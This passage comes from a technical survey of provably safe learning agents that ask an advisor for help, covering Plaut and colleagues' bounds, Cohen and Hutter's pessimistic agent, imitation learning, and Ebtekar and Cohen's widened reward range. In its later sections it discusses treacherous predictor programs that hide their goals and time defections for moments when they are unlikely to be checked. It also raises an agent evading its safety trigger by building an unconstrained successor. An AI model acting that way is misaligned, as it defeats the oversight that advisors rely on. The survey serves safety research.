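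The proof divides the interval from 0 to 1 into equal sections and uses a coin toss to decide which of two actions is safe in each. The other action is most dangerous in the middle of the section and harmless at its edges, so the safe action can change at every edge without violating local generalization. An answer in one section reveals nothing about any other, so the agent can only guess in sections where it has never asked.

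Suppose L = 1 and the agent asks 1,000 questions in a million steps. With 10,000 sections, the wrong action causes a catastrophe with probability 1 in 20,000 at the middle of a section, and 1 in 40,000 on average. The agent never asks a question in at least 9,000 of the sections. It spends about 900,000 steps in them and guesses wrong on about half. The expected number of catastrophes is 450,000/40,000, or about 11, and the chance of having none is about 1 in 77,000.

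The number of sections has to be much larger than the number of questions and much smaller than T. With only 1,000 sections, the agent could ask about each one. With a million, each wrong action would do so little harm that an agent that was wrong on every step would still survive with probability at least 0.6.

In this construction, the advisor's policy can assign any combination of actions to the sections, so the VC dimension of the class equals the number of sections and has no upper limit as T grows. Plaut and colleagues therefore have to restrict the class to get a positive result.

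### Few mistakes, all of them cheap

They offer two possible restrictions on the policy class. The first requires the class to have a finite Littlestone dimension d, and allows inputs to arrive in any order, including the worst. The second only requires a finite VC dimension d, but the inputs must be σ-smooth, meaning that the probability of an input falling in any region is at most 1/σ times that region's share of the input space. With σ = 0.1, for example, a region that makes up 1% of the space can receive at most 10% of the probability.

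In both cases, a finite cover can replace the infinite class. Under the first restriction, (eT/d)^d policies are enough to include one that matches the advisor on every input. Under the second, (41/ε)^d policies are enough to include one that differs from the advisor on at most a fraction ε of the input space.

The algorithm uses a version of Hedge, a standard learning method that gives each policy in the cover a weight and lowers that weight when the policy is wrong. For two actions, each step goes roughly as follows.

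1. Draw a policy at random in proportion to the weights, and see which action it proposes.
2. With a small probability p, ask the advisor as a check, and lower the weight of every policy that would have acted differently.
3. Look through a record of past advice for the nearest input at which the advisor took the proposed action. If it is more than a distance r away, ask the advisor and add the answer to the record.
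4. If there was no reason to ask, take the proposed action.

Neither half of the algorithm would work alone. Hedge keeps the number of mistakes small, but any one of them could be fatal. An agent that only copied the advice from the most similar situation would make only minor mistakes, but it could make one on almost every step. To keep the total risk small over T steps, r would have to be well below 1/T, and covering the input space that finely could take more than T questions.

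With both halves, regret is at most L·r times the number of mistakes. Under the first restriction, Hedge's proposals differ from the advisor's action on at most 2·ln(size of the cover)/p² steps on average. (The second restriction adds a term for inputs on which no policy in the cover matches the advisor.) Each mistake adds at most L·r to the difference between the two survival probabilities, because the agent takes a proposed action only if the advisor took it at an input within distance r.

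The checks in step 2 add about p·T questions. A step 3 question about a wrong proposed action counts towards the mistakes already bounded. If the proposed action was right, the input must be more than r away from every earlier input of the same kind with the same answer, because otherwise the agent would have accepted the action from the record without asking. A bounded space can hold only a limited number of points that far apart, roughly (1/r)^n for an n-dimensional space of width 1.

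For a million steps, one-dimensional inputs between 0 and 1, L = 1 and a Littlestone dimension of 1, Plaut and colleagues' formulas give r = 0.0001 and p = 0.1. The agent makes about 100,000 random checks and, ignoring constants, asks about 10,000 more questions when inputs are unfamiliar. It makes at most about 2,960 mistakes, which together lower its chance of survival by at most 0.30. For a trillion steps, the same calculation limits the reduction to 0.006.

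### The price of each extra dimension

In n dimensions, leaving out logarithms and constants, the bounds are

regret ≤ T^(−1/(2n+1)) and questions ≤ T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)).

The constants include L, the dimension d of the class and, for smooth inputs, 1/σ. The table omits these factors, so its first row gives a regret of 0.01, whereas the full calculation gave 0.30.

| Input dimension n | Steps T | Regret | Questions | Share of steps |
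|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁶ | 0.01 | 100,000 | 10% |
| 1 | 10¹² | 0.0001 | 10 billion | 1% |
| 10 | 10⁶ | 0.52 | 720,000 | 72% |
| 10 | 10¹² | 0.27 | 520 billion | 52% |

Halving the regret bound requires a run 8 times as long in one dimension and about two million (2²¹) times as long in ten. Halving the share of steps on which the agent asks the advisor requires a run 64 times as long in one dimension and about 4.4 trillion times as long in ten.

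The cause is the number of situations that count as different. Ten intervals of length 0.1 cover the range from 0 to 1, but covering a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 takes ten billion cubes with sides of length 0.1. The agent has to ask the advisor about a substantial fraction of these cubes before it can rely on similarity.

With more than two actions, Plaut and colleagues run one copy of the algorithm per action to predict whether the advisor would take that action. Both bounds then grow in proportion to the number of actions.

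### The dial and the corridor again

Safety guarantees still depend on similarity between situations when the class of advisor policies has finite VC dimension. Suppose every departure from the advisor's action is fatal. The inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, and the advisor takes action B inside one unknown interval and A everywhere else. The class of such policies has a VC dimension of 2. Plaut and colleagues prove that without local generalization, any agent whose number of questions grows more slowly than the number of time steps, T, is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case.

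The argument resembles the example of the corridor with one fatal panel. Suppose the interval is one of 10,000 equal sections and the agent asks 1,000 questions in a million steps. It has at most a 10% chance of finding the right section. If it doesn't find it, it will still receive about 100 inputs there, and taking A on any of them ends the run. If it tries B in a section where it hasn't asked, that section is almost certainly the wrong one.

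Local generalization also makes some classes learnable that an ordinary online learner cannot learn, even if it sees the right answer after every step. Thresholds on a continuous line have infinite Littlestone dimension, so an adversary can keep such a learner making mistakes forever. Plaut and colleagues give a second algorithm, for one-dimensional inputs, that handles thresholds whatever order the inputs arrive in. It divides the line into short intervals, asks the advisor once in each interval it visits, and then copies that answer within the interval. After a certain number of uses, it splits the interval in half and asks again in each half. Copying can go wrong only in an interval that contains a point where the advisor switches actions, and each split halves the loss from those mistakes.

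If the advisor's policy has K stretches with a constant action, and the intervals start with length 1/g, the regret over T steps is at most 2LKT/g². For inputs between 0 and 1, the agent asks at most 5g questions. For the operator who stops 0.1 below the limit, K = 2 and L = 10. Over a million steps with g = 31,600, the agent asks at most 158,000 questions and lowers its chance of survival by at most 0.04. The algorithm doesn't need to know the policy class. Plaut and colleagues leave open whether every class with a finite VC dimension is learnable when the inputs can arrive in the worst order.

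### From staying safe to earning reward

In the results so far, the agent's only goal has been to avoid catastrophe, and its actions did not have to affect the situations it met next. The 2024 paper ended with the question of whether an agent could also earn high reward in an MDP with irreversible moves and no resets, while asking for help less and less often. In February 2025, Plaut and colleagues answered that any algorithm that avoids catastrophe in their earlier setting also earns high reward in such an MDP. The 2026 journal version, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, allows infinitely many states and builds the proof from three reductions, each of which turns a solution to one problem into a solution to another.

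The first reduction starts with a learner that sees the advisor's action after every step. Plaut and colleagues instead let it see the action only on randomly selected steps, k out of T on average. This increases its number of mistakes by a factor of at most about T/k. A class with Littlestone dimension d has a learner that makes at most d mistakes when it sees every action, so it makes at most about d·T/k when it sees only k on average.

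The second reduction adds the similarity check, which limits the cost of each mistake to L·r, as before.

The third changes only the proof, not the algorithm. Local generalization now has to hold for transitions. If the agent copies advice from a nearby state, the probability of ending up in any given set of states must change by at most L times the distance between the two states. If these changes total 0.03 over the run, then at every step the agent's probability of being in any given set of states is within 0.03 of what the advisor's would have been if it had acted alone. In the worst case, the agent loses 0.03 units of reward on each of T steps because of this difference, plus at most one unit directly for each mistaken action.

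The proof relies on the agent never seeing payoffs. It therefore behaves the same way whatever counts as a catastrophe, so the guarantee holds for every definition of catastrophe that satisfies local generalization. One such definition is a move into states that the advisor's own action would have been less likely to reach. Avoiding catastrophe in one particular environment would not be enough for this argument, since a parked car avoids crashes without getting anywhere.

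Regret and the number of questions both grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), up to logarithms and constants. Regret is the total reward the advisor would have earned from the same starting point, minus what the agent earned. With one-dimensional states, L = 1, a Littlestone dimension of 1 and a million steps, the agent makes about 31,600 random checks and at most 32 mistakes. Each mistake shifts the agent's chances by at most 0.001, for a total of about 0.032, so the agent loses at most about 31,700 units of reward out of a possible million. In ten dimensions, the formula gives about 534,000 questions and a loss of the same order. Halving the average loss per step requires a run 16 times as long in one dimension and about four million times as long in ten.

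Plaut and colleagues note that Ortner and Ryabko obtained a regret bound with the same exponent in 2012, for infinite-state environments in which every mistake is recoverable. Judged by the exponent alone, the advisor therefore offsets the added difficulty of traps. In one dimension the exponent is 3/4, and undiscounted regret in Kosoy's theorem grows with the horizon at the same rate. Kosoy's exponent doesn't increase in higher dimensions, but the theorem covers only a finite set of hypotheses.

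The later paper also bounds the risk of catastrophe at T^(−1/(2n+2)). This is slightly weaker than the earlier bound of T^(−1/(2n+1)), but the new algorithm makes fewer queries to the advisor. With 100,000 queries in the one-dimensional example, its bound falls to about 0.0001, ignoring constants, compared with 0.01 for the earlier algorithm. The improvement comes from the first reduction, which uses the assumption that one policy in the class matches the advisor perfectly.

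The measure of risk has changed as well. In the slides for their 2025 conference talk, Plaut and colleagues already compare the logarithms of the two survival probabilities instead of the probabilities themselves. If an advisor survives only one run in a thousand, the difference between the probabilities can't exceed 0.001 even if the agent always dies, whereas that agent fails by the logarithmic measure. The new bound requires every action to leave some minimum chance of survival, and it gets worse as that minimum shrinks. The reward theorem avoids this requirement by using sums instead of logarithms.

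### What the agent must be given

The agent can handle an infinite class and infinitely many states without a prior or a model of its environment, even if the advisor is imperfect. But it learns only to do what the advisor does. It doesn't use rewards, so it cannot discover that another action is safe and earns more reward.

The advisor must also be perfectly consistent, because a policy in Plaut and colleagues' model assigns exactly one action to each situation. This excludes the advisor in the three-button example, who usually pressed C and sometimes A. It also excludes a doctor who treats the same case differently on different days, unless the encoding includes whatever caused the difference.

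The agent still needs a realizability assumption, because it has to know a class of policies that contains the advisor's. But the assumption now applies to a person's choices instead of the whole environment, which helps when the choices are simpler than the environment. For example, a driver's rule for when to brake may be short even though traffic has no short description.

Computing time is a bigger obstacle. The 2024 algorithm updates a weight for every policy in the cover, so its running time grows at least in proportion to the size of the cover times T. In the one-dimensional example with a million steps, the formula for smooth inputs allows a cover of up to 410,000 policies for a class of VC dimension 1, 170 billion for VC dimension 2, and about 10⁵⁶ for VC dimension 10. Some methods avoid listing a cover explicitly, and Plaut and colleagues suggest studying them in later work. They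 say their algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

The similarity check is also hard to carry out. The theorem assumes that the agent measures distances perfectly. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, but no such detector exists. If a detector wrongly classified a dangerous state as familiar, the agent could act on advice that doesn't apply, and L·r would no longer limit the loss from a mistake.

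High-dimensional states still require many questions, even with perfect distances. If the encoding kept every pixel of a ten-by-ten image, n would be 100, and under the formula the agent could ask questions on up to 87% of a trillion steps. Plaut and colleagues suggest giving the agent a set of recorded examples at the start, so the advisor wouldn't have to cover the whole space with live answers.

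When actions affect later states, smoothness restricts the environment. The probability of moving to any set of states can be at most 1/σ times the weight of that set in some fixed baseline distribution. If a fatal action always leads to the same dead state, the baseline must give that state a weight of at least σ. Classes with a finite Littlestone dimension don't need this condition, but they exclude even simple thresholds on a continuous range.

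### Abstaining instead of asking

An advisor may not be available. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Sarah Liaw and Plaut study an agent that can instead decline to act. On each step, the agent either abstains, for a reward of 0, or commits, which means it follows an already trained policy. The reward for committing is at most 1 but has no lower bound. Its expected value changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs and is positive at a central point that represents the most familiar situation. The inputs are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, and the agent sees a noisy reward only when it commits.

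Liaw and Plaut prove that an agent in this position has to be cautious. If very distant inputs are common enough for the average distance from the centre to be infinite, an agent that always commits on its first step can have infinite expected regret. But caution doesn't always help. Suppose every input lies at distance T, and committing always gives a reward of either 1 or 1 − LT. The agent may miss T units of reward if it never commits, and may lose about LT if it commits even once. Its worst-case regret therefore grows in proportion to T whatever it does.

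The algorithm always abstains outside a ball of radius ln T around the centre. It divides the ball into small cubes and commits in each cube until it can conclude from the rewards, with high confidence, that committing there is harmful. Some of these trials go badly, but the loss from each is limited because every input in the ball is within ln T of the centre. For a million steps, the radius is about 14, and the loss from one bad trial is at most about 14·L.

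Ignoring constants, the regret is at most

T^((n+1)/(n+2)) · (ln T)^(n+1) + T · P(input outside the ball).

The second term is the reward that the agent may miss by abstaining far from the centre. If the chance of an input beyond distance R falls as 1/R, this term is about 7% of a million steps. If that chance falls exponentially, the term can be negligible.

Because of the logarithms in the first term, the bound is useful only when T is very large. An agent that always abstains loses at most T, so a useful bound must be below T. The first term falls below T after roughly 20 million steps in one dimension and about 10³⁹⁰ steps in ten. Liaw and Plaut describe the bound as most meaningful for inputs with few dimensions.

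The agent also needs to know L and to have a default that is safe in every situation. A program that flags suspicious payments can leave a case to the usual procedure, but a car in fast traffic has no such default. The model also contains no traps. Liaw and Plaut point out that an error is irreparable in this model only for a fixed T, because over a long enough run any finite loss becomes small compared with the total reward. With a trap, such as a dead panel, the agent keeps losing reward for as long as the run continues.

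## Infinitely many hypotheses weighted by a prior

The agents of Plaut and colleagues can handle an infinite class because they never model their environment. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and various co-authors allow infinitely many hypotheses but give them unequal weights. A typical prior gives a hypothesis the weight 2⁻ᵇ, where b is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A 10-bit hypothesis starts with a weight of about a thousandth, and a 20-bit one with about a millionth. With a suitable encoding, the weights of all programs add up to at most 1.

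When a prior weights infinitely many hypotheses, a guarantee can depend on w, the prior weight of the true hypothesis, instead of on the number of hypotheses. How much this helps depends on whether the guarantee contains ln(1/w) or 1/w. If the true hypothesis takes 1,000 bits to describe, ln(1/w) is about 693, while 1/w is 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹.

The bound is logarithmic when the agent may make mistakes. Suppose every hypothesis is deterministic, and the agent predicts whatever a weighted majority of the remaining hypotheses predicts. Each mistake then eliminates at least half of the remaining weight. The true hypothesis is never eliminated, so the remaining weight can't fall below its prior weight w, and the agent makes at most log₂(1/w) mistakes, which is 1,000 in this example. For hypotheses that involve chance, a similar argument limits the total prediction error to ln(1/w) nats, which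 equals ln N for N equally weighted hypotheses.

A prior removes the need for a finite list of hypotheses, but it doesn't make questions more informative. The factor 1/w appears when the agent may act only if every hypothesis at least as likely as the truth agrees. A question may then eliminate only one rival of weight w, and there can be nearly 1/w such rivals, as in the corridor with one fatal panel.

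### Planning for the worst plausible case

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) designed an agent that considers a countable class of environments and a countable class of advisor policies. In these environments, the next observation can depend on the entire history.

1. Rank the environments by current belief, and keep the most likely ones until together they hold more than a fraction β of the belief.
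2. Find the plan with the highest worst-case score among the environments kept. That score is the pessimistic value.
3. Draw one environment and one advisor policy at random from current beliefs, and compute the score that this advisor would get in this environment.
4. Delegate if that score exceeds the pessimistic value by more than a random margin, or if the pessimistic value is 0. Otherwise, follow the plan.

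For example, the margin can be drawn uniformly between 0 and 2. If the pessimistic value is 0.3 and the drawn score is 0.9, the agent then delegates with probability 0.3. The second trigger, a pessimistic value of 0, occurs only finitely many times, because Cohen and Hutter assume that the true rewards never fall below some small positive number.

They prove that, with probability 1, the agent's own policy eventually scores at least as well as the advisor's and the probability of delegating goes to zero. Both results assume that the true environment and the true advisor policy are in their respective hypothesis classes.

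Neither result gives a rate of convergence. An agent that asked with probability 1/ln t on step t would satisfy the second result and still ask about 79,000 questions in its first million steps. Cohen and Hutter would have preferred finite bounds, but for environments this general they knew only of bounds on how well an agent predicts the results of its own policy. The first result also compares the two policies from the agent's current position, so it does not guarantee that the agent avoids traps.

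### Events without precedent

Protection comes from a separate theorem about events that have never happened before. An event here is anything that a program can recognise from the history and the latest action. The class must contain every environment that a program can simulate within certain limits on time and memory, and the program that recognises the event must run within related limits. The probability that the agent is ever the first to cause a given event is then at most

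(1−β) / w_E.

Here w_E is the prior weight of an environment that behaves exactly like the true environment until the event happens and then gives a reward of 0 forever.

No observation before the event can distinguish the true environment from its twin, so their relative weights stay the same. As long as the agent keeps the twin under consideration, any plan that immediately causes the event has a pessimistic value of 0, so the agent either follows a better plan or delegates. The agent can drop the twin only if its weight on the true environment falls far below the prior weight, which is unlikely by Ville's inequality.

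If the advisor would never cause the event, it probably never happens. Designers don't have to describe the event, or even think of it, which is the main attraction of this approach.

The guarantee requires extreme pessimism. Suppose the true environment takes 1,000 bits to describe and the event adds 100. To keep the risk below 1%, β has to be within about 10⁻³³³ of 1. The theorem therefore depends on 1/w, and without rates we cannot tell how many questions such an agent would ask. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the advisor act for a while at the start, so that the true environment has a larger weight when the agent takes over.

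The two-button panel shows why the class has to be so rich. Suppose a dead panel gives a reward of 0.1 per step instead of 0, γ = 0.99, and the agent considers only the two possible panels and two advisors, one who always presses A and one who always presses B. Whichever button the agent plans to press, the worst case is a dead panel and a score of about 0.11. Because this score isn't 0, the agent delegates only when the random comparison makes it, which happens 22% of the time. Otherwise it presses a button without knowing which one is safe. Averaged over the two panels, it destroys its panel on the first press 39% of the time.

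Suppose we add two hypotheses, one under which the first press of A ends all reward forever and one under which the first press of B does. If the agent keeps both, every plan has a worst-case score of 0, so it delegates. The advisor presses A, the reward continues, and the agent has evidence that A is harmless. Kosoy's agent would learn this from the advisor's choice alone, because its hypotheses link the advisor's behaviour to what is safe. Cohen and Hutter's agent keeps separate beliefs about the advisor and the environment, so it learns about safety only from what happens after the press.

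### When the advisor takes the last step

The agent can also outperform its advisor. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the advisor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin. Heads earns a reward of 1 and tails earns 0.5. They prove that, for any β, the agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run.

If the advisor made every choice, an outside observer would rarely become 99% sure that the choices don't come from a fair coin, but with the agent this is certain to happen. The theorem about precedents also applies to this event, so for β close enough to 1, the agent is very unlikely to make the choice that brings the observer to 99%. Oddly, the advisor must usually make it, on a step when the agent has delegated. The agent's earlier choices bring the observer close to 99%, and an ordinary coin flip by the advisor is then enough to reach it.

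Nobody is harmed in this example, but an advisor who would never cause a catastrophe while acting alone may cause one in a situation the agent has created.

### Imitation without resets

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, proved a finite bound for an agent that only imitates. Like the agents of Plaut and colleagues, it doesn't use rewards or need a model of the environment. Its hypotheses are a countable class of advisor policies, which can be stochastic and depend on the entire history, and it needs no information about which situations are similar.

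The imitator ranks the policies by the weight it currently gives them. It selects every policy whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that policy and all those ranked above it. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any selected policy assigns to it. It takes each action with that probability, and asks the advisor with the remaining probability.

Suppose the imitator considers two policies plausible. One presses A with probability 0.9 and C with probability 0.1, and the other presses them with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. The imitator presses A with probability 0.7 and C with probability 0.1, and asks for help with the remaining probability of 0.2.

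As long as it takes the true policy seriously, it never does anything on its own that the advisor would never do. The probability that the true policy ever drops out is at most α/w, so α has to be well below w. If q is the probability of asking on a given step and |A| is the number of actions, the expected sum of q³ over the whole endless run is at most

(|A| / α³) · (24/w + 12).

Since α must be smaller than w, the bound grows at least as fast as 1/w⁴, which is worse than ln(1/w) or 1/w. For a 1,000-bit advisor, it exceeds 10¹²⁰⁰.

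The bound is also large for small classes. With w = 0.01, α = 0.0001 and two actions, it is 4.8×10¹⁵. Each step adds at most 1 to the sum, so the bound gives no information about runs shorter than 4.8×10¹⁵ steps. Even for longer runs, it doesn't limit the total number of questions. An imitator that asked with probability 1/√t on step t would keep the sum of cubes below 3, but it would ask about 2,000 questions in the first million steps, and the total would keep growing without limit.

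Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on w disappointing and don't know whether it can be improved. In their toy example, the imitator does far better than the bound. A travel agency employee recommends restaurants to three clients, choosing four yes-or-no features each time. For each client and feature, the employee says yes with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so there are 3¹², or about half a million, possible policies. A client quits if the recommendations clearly don't follow the right probabilities. In 20 runs, each with 32,768 steps and about 12,300 recommendations, the imitator asked an average of about 487 questions and no client quit. If all the policies start with equal weight, the theorem's bound for this example is about 2×10⁵⁰.

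The example is easy because each answer provides evidence about four features at once, and many rival policies predict something different. The worst case is again like the corridor, where many policies each differ from the true one on a single step. Cohen and colleagues suggest beginning with a period of pure observation. If half of the rivals confidently predict the wrong action on each step, the true policy's weight nearly doubles each time, and about 1,000 steps are enough to make a 1,000-bit policy likely, but observation hardly helps if each step eliminates only one rival.

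A further theorem limits the probability that the imitator will cause events that the advisor would cause only rarely. It holds if the true policy stays in the serious set and neither the environment nor the advisor reacts to who chose an action. The limit is very loose. With the same w, α and number of actions as before, it guarantees a risk below 1% over 1,000 steps only if the advisor's own risk is below about e^(−78,000,000).

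The algorithm's definition gives a better limit for a run this short. Including the times when it asks, the imitator can at most double the probability of any action, so over 1,000 steps it can multiply the probability of an event by at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰. This limit is still far too weak for an advisor with a one-in-a-million risk of catastrophe.

### The dispute over the number of questions

Cohen presented the imitation result in the post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. The inner alignment problem is the concern that a search for programs that predict well may select one with goals of its own. Such a program could predict correctly for a long time, then make a false prediction when that served its goals. Commenters on the post called such programs treacherous.

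In Christiano's example from the same debate, the number of questions grows in proportion to 1/w because each bad hypothesis disagrees with the truth at a different time. Cohen agreed that this could happen and added that the proved bound was even worse.

But Cohen found the example "pretty preposterous" as a description of the real world. If the agent's first observation were a paragraph of text, at least half of the hypotheses that started out more likely than the truth would have predicted something else. As long as observations kept ruling out half of these rivals, the number of questions would grow only with ln(1/w). If that ever stopped, the remaining rivals would be treacherous programs capable of predicting correctly, and the number of further questions would be at most proportional to the ratio of those programs' prior weight to the weight of the truth.

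Much of the debate was about the size of that ratio. Christiano thought that if a model of a person took a trillion bits, an honest model might well need 100 bits more than a treacherous one. The ratio would then be about 2¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰, which would make the method unworkable. Cohen expected the honest model to be shorter, because a treacherous program has to compute both the truth and when to depart from it. Christiano replied that part of a program can take more bits to describe than the whole, because a short program can generate a longer one and run it. The shortest description of a person might therefore be a program that derives a model of that person by reasoning.

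Cohen also argued that one question is enough to stop a single treacherous program, however large its weight. Christiano answered that if one such program is 100 bits shorter than the honest model, there should be about 2¹⁰⁰ others that are also shorter, since one can pad a program with useless bits. Cohen accepted this.

Cohen and Christiano also disagreed about when treacherous programs would act. Cohen expected many of them to choose the same important moments, so that one question would eliminate many at once. The programs could use up the advisor's time by spreading out their attempts, Cohen argued, but no single program would gain anything by doing its part. Christiano replied that a treacherous program should avoid moments when the agent is sure to ask, and that if there are twice as many competent treacherous programs as questions the agent can ask, some of them should find a moment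 when it probably won't ask.

Another commenter suggested that treacherous programs might all imitate the truth until the agent no longer took the truth seriously, and only then act. If α is far enough below w, the truth almost certainly never drops out, so this strategy fails, but the bound on the number of questions becomes larger.

Kosoy's sketch of a threshold method made Cohen's argument precise for deterministic hypotheses, but it didn't determine how large the ratio is. Kosoy had also warned that a sequence of actions could be dangerous even if each action came from a different harmless hypothesis.

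### Widening the range of rewards

In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen describe an agent that doesn't have to ask its advisor every time its hypotheses disagree. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's hypotheses also allow rewards as low as −L, where L is a large number that the designer chooses. After a long run of good rewards, the agent therefore has little to gain from an untested scheme and, as far as it knows, a great deal to lose.

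Most of the time, the agent follows the plan with the highest expected score, averaged over all computable environments. It hands control to one of its advisors on two kinds of occasion:

- **Exploration.** On step t, it starts a trial with probability t^(−1/3). A randomly chosen advisor then acts for ln t / (6(1−γ)) steps.
- **Safety.** It hands over control whenever its best plan has an expected score of −1 or less.

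Suppose L = 10, and the agent's best plan yields a reward of −10 forever with probability p and 1 forever otherwise. Its expected score is 1 − 11p, so the agent hands over control once p reaches 18%. With L = 1,000, it hands over control once p reaches 0.2%.

The safety trigger can't fire very often. An expected score of −1 requires a substantial probability of negative rewards. In the true environment these never come, so the hypotheses that predicted them lose weight. The total amount of such prediction error is at most ln(1/w), and Ebtekar and Cohen deduce that the expected number of safety triggers over the whole endless run is at most

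L · ln(1/w) / (1−γ).

For L = 10, γ = 0.99 and a 1,000-bit environment, this is about 693,000.

Their regret theorem compares the agent with its best advisor. On each step, take the difference between the score that this advisor would get from the agent's current position and the score that the agent will get. Count it as 0 if the agent does better. Over T steps, the expected sum of the squared differences is at most

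T^(2/3) · [ ln T / (4(1−γ)) + 6(L+1)² + 4(L+2)² · ln(1/w) / s² ] + 12(L+1)² · T^(1/3) / (1−γ)² + 8L(L+1)² · ln(1/w) / (1−γ)³,

where s is the probability that a trial uses that advisor. The main terms grow as T^(2/3), so the sum of the differences themselves grows at most as T^(5/6), up to logarithms. This is slower than T, and it depends on the true environment only through ln(1/w).

### How many steps the bound needs

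With L = 10, a single advisor (s = 1), γ = 0.99 and a true environment of 1,000 bits, the largest term is 4 · 12² · 693 · T^(2/3), or about 400,000 · T^(2/3). Each squared difference is at most 1, so the bound is informative only when it is below T. That requires about 6.4×10¹⁶ steps, or about two billion years at one step per second. To bring the bound on the average squared difference down to 0.01, the run has to be a million times longer.

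The advisor also acts for much of the early part of the run. Around the millionth step, a new trial has a 1% chance of starting at each step and lasts about 230 steps, so the advisor acts about 70% of the time. Around the trillionth step, this falls to about 4%.

The logarithm still makes an enormous difference. If the theorem contained 1/w instead of ln(1/w), the required number of steps would be about 10⁹¹¹.

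### Safety as never being first

The safety theorem concerns events that a program can recognise from the history and the latest action. Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises a given event. If

L ≥ 2^(K+C),

the agent's own plan never triggers the event until an advisor has done so. C is a constant that depends on the programming language.

Like Cohen and Hutter's proof, the argument pairs every environment in the class with a "doomed twin" that is identical until the event happens and then gives −L forever. Describing the twin takes roughly K more bits, so the agent always assigns the twins at least a fraction of about 2^(−K) of its belief, whichever environments are currently most likely. If L is large enough, that fraction lowers the expected score after the event to −1 or less. The agent therefore chooses another action, or hands over control if it has nothing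 better.

This improves on the earlier theorem because there is no probability of failure and the required L doesn't depend on w. Cohen and Hutter's agent needed a level of pessimism that matched the weight of one particular twin, which requires 1,100 bits in the earlier example. Here, only the 100 bits for the event count, plus the constant, are needed.

But 2¹⁰⁰ is still enormous, and L also appears in the regret bound. The table uses the same advisor, γ and environment as before. It ignores C, so the true requirements are higher.

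| Bits to describe the event | L | Steps before the regret bound is informative | Limit on safety triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 6.4×10¹⁶ | 693,000 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 2.5×10²⁸ | 71 million |
| 32 | 4.3 billion | 1.3×10⁶⁸ | 3×10¹⁴ |
| 100 | 1.3×10³⁰ | 8.9×10¹⁹⁰ | 8.8×10³⁴ |

With L = 10, the theorem covers only the few events that can be described in about three bits. Each extra bit doubles L and makes the required run about 64 times longer, as does doubling the number of hypotheses under Kosoy's N⁶ bound.

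### Why the number of hypotheses drops out

Kosoy's agent asks the advisor whenever two surviving hypotheses disagree about whether an action is permitted, so adding hypotheses can increase the number of questions. Here, exploration follows a fixed schedule, so the agent starts its trials at the same rate whether it considers ten environments or infinitely many.

This agent also has less to learn than Kosoy's. To match its best advisor, it only has to predict the results of its own policy and of each advisor's. It observes both, and ln(1/w) bounds the total error of such predictions. Kosoy's agent has to match the optimal policy, including in situations where it has not yet observed that policy's results.

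The agent treats every sufficiently simple new event as potentially disastrous and leaves it to an advisor to act first, so it never has to find out whether an action is safe.

In the corridor, the agent still needs an advisor's help in every room to be safe. The event "someone presses A in room 517" takes about ten bits to describe, plus some overhead. If L is large enough to cover such events, an advisor must make the first press of A in each of the 1,023 rooms, just as the learner that must never err had to ask in every room. If L is much smaller, the agent may see A work in a few rooms and then press it in the fatal one. L therefore has to grow roughly in proportion to the number of rooms, and so does the limit on safety triggers.

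### Harms that take many bits to describe

A harm that is complex to describe can still be the first instance of a simple kind of event. Suppose a laboratory agent's advisors have never made a new compound, and one possible new compound is poisonous. Its formula may take 300 bits to write down, but making it would also be the first time anyone had made a new compound. If L covers that simpler event, the agent won't make the poison before an advisor has made a new compound.

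The protection fails when every simple description of the act already has a precedent. Suppose an agent prescribes medicines, and one pair of common drugs is fatal to patients with a certain genetic variant. The advisors have prescribed both drugs many times and treated many patients with the variant, but have never given both drugs to a patient with the variant. Specifying two drugs from about 1,000 and one variant from about 4,000 takes 32 bits. Before allowing for the constant, the theorem covers this event only if L is at least 4.3 billion, and the regret bound is then uninformative for the first 10⁶⁸ steps. With a smaller L, the agent may still avoid the fatal prescription because of other evidence, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

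Raising L also makes the agent avoid more harmless novelties. As Ebtekar and Cohen point out, an outcome that requires more skill than any advisor has is unprecedented. The agent may be unable to reach it even if it would be beneficial.

### Harmless precedents

Suppose an advisor once opened a valve when the tank above it was empty, and nothing happened. That action now has a precedent, so the theorem no longer guarantees that the agent won't open the valve when the tank is full and the water would flood a building.

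The more specific event of opening the valve while the gauge reads full is still new. It takes only a few more bits to describe, so a somewhat larger L would cover it. But if there is no gauge, nothing in the agent's history distinguishes the two cases. The theorem then can't rule out the flood, however large L is, because it applies only to events that a program can recognise from the history.

A larger L also covers repetitions. The agent's own plan can't cause the nth occurrence of an event as long as

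n · (log₂(n+1))² ≤ L / 2^(K+C).

If L is 100 times the minimum for a first occurrence, advisors have to cause the first nine occurrences. Leaving early occurrences to advisors would help on the earlier panel that misled an agent with only two hypotheses, where A is safe for a hundred presses and fatal on the next. If L is about 4,500 times the minimum, the agent leaves the first 101 presses to its advisors, and an advisor who knows about the danger would stop after a hundred.

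All of this assumes that the advisors never trigger the harmful event themselves. Ebtekar and Cohen note that an advisor takes over in whatever situation earlier decisions, including the agent's own, have led to, and that future work needs to study how feasible the assumption is under those conditions. They also note that the agent might get around the safety trigger by building a successor without the widened reward range. An advisor who then took control of the original agent might be unable to stop the successor.

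## What realistic hypothesis classes do to the safety assumptions

A hypothesis class that describes a real laboratory or road has to contain far more than the panels and dials of the small examples. A richer class makes the bounds larger, and it also makes assumptions that looked harmless in those examples harder to justify.

### When the truth is missing

Suppose a laboratory robot can add a reagent to a mixture for a reward of 1, or wait for a reward of 0.5. The reagent is harmless in dry air but explodes in humid air, which destroys the laboratory for good. The advisor knows this and always waits on humid days, but adds the reagent half the time on dry days.

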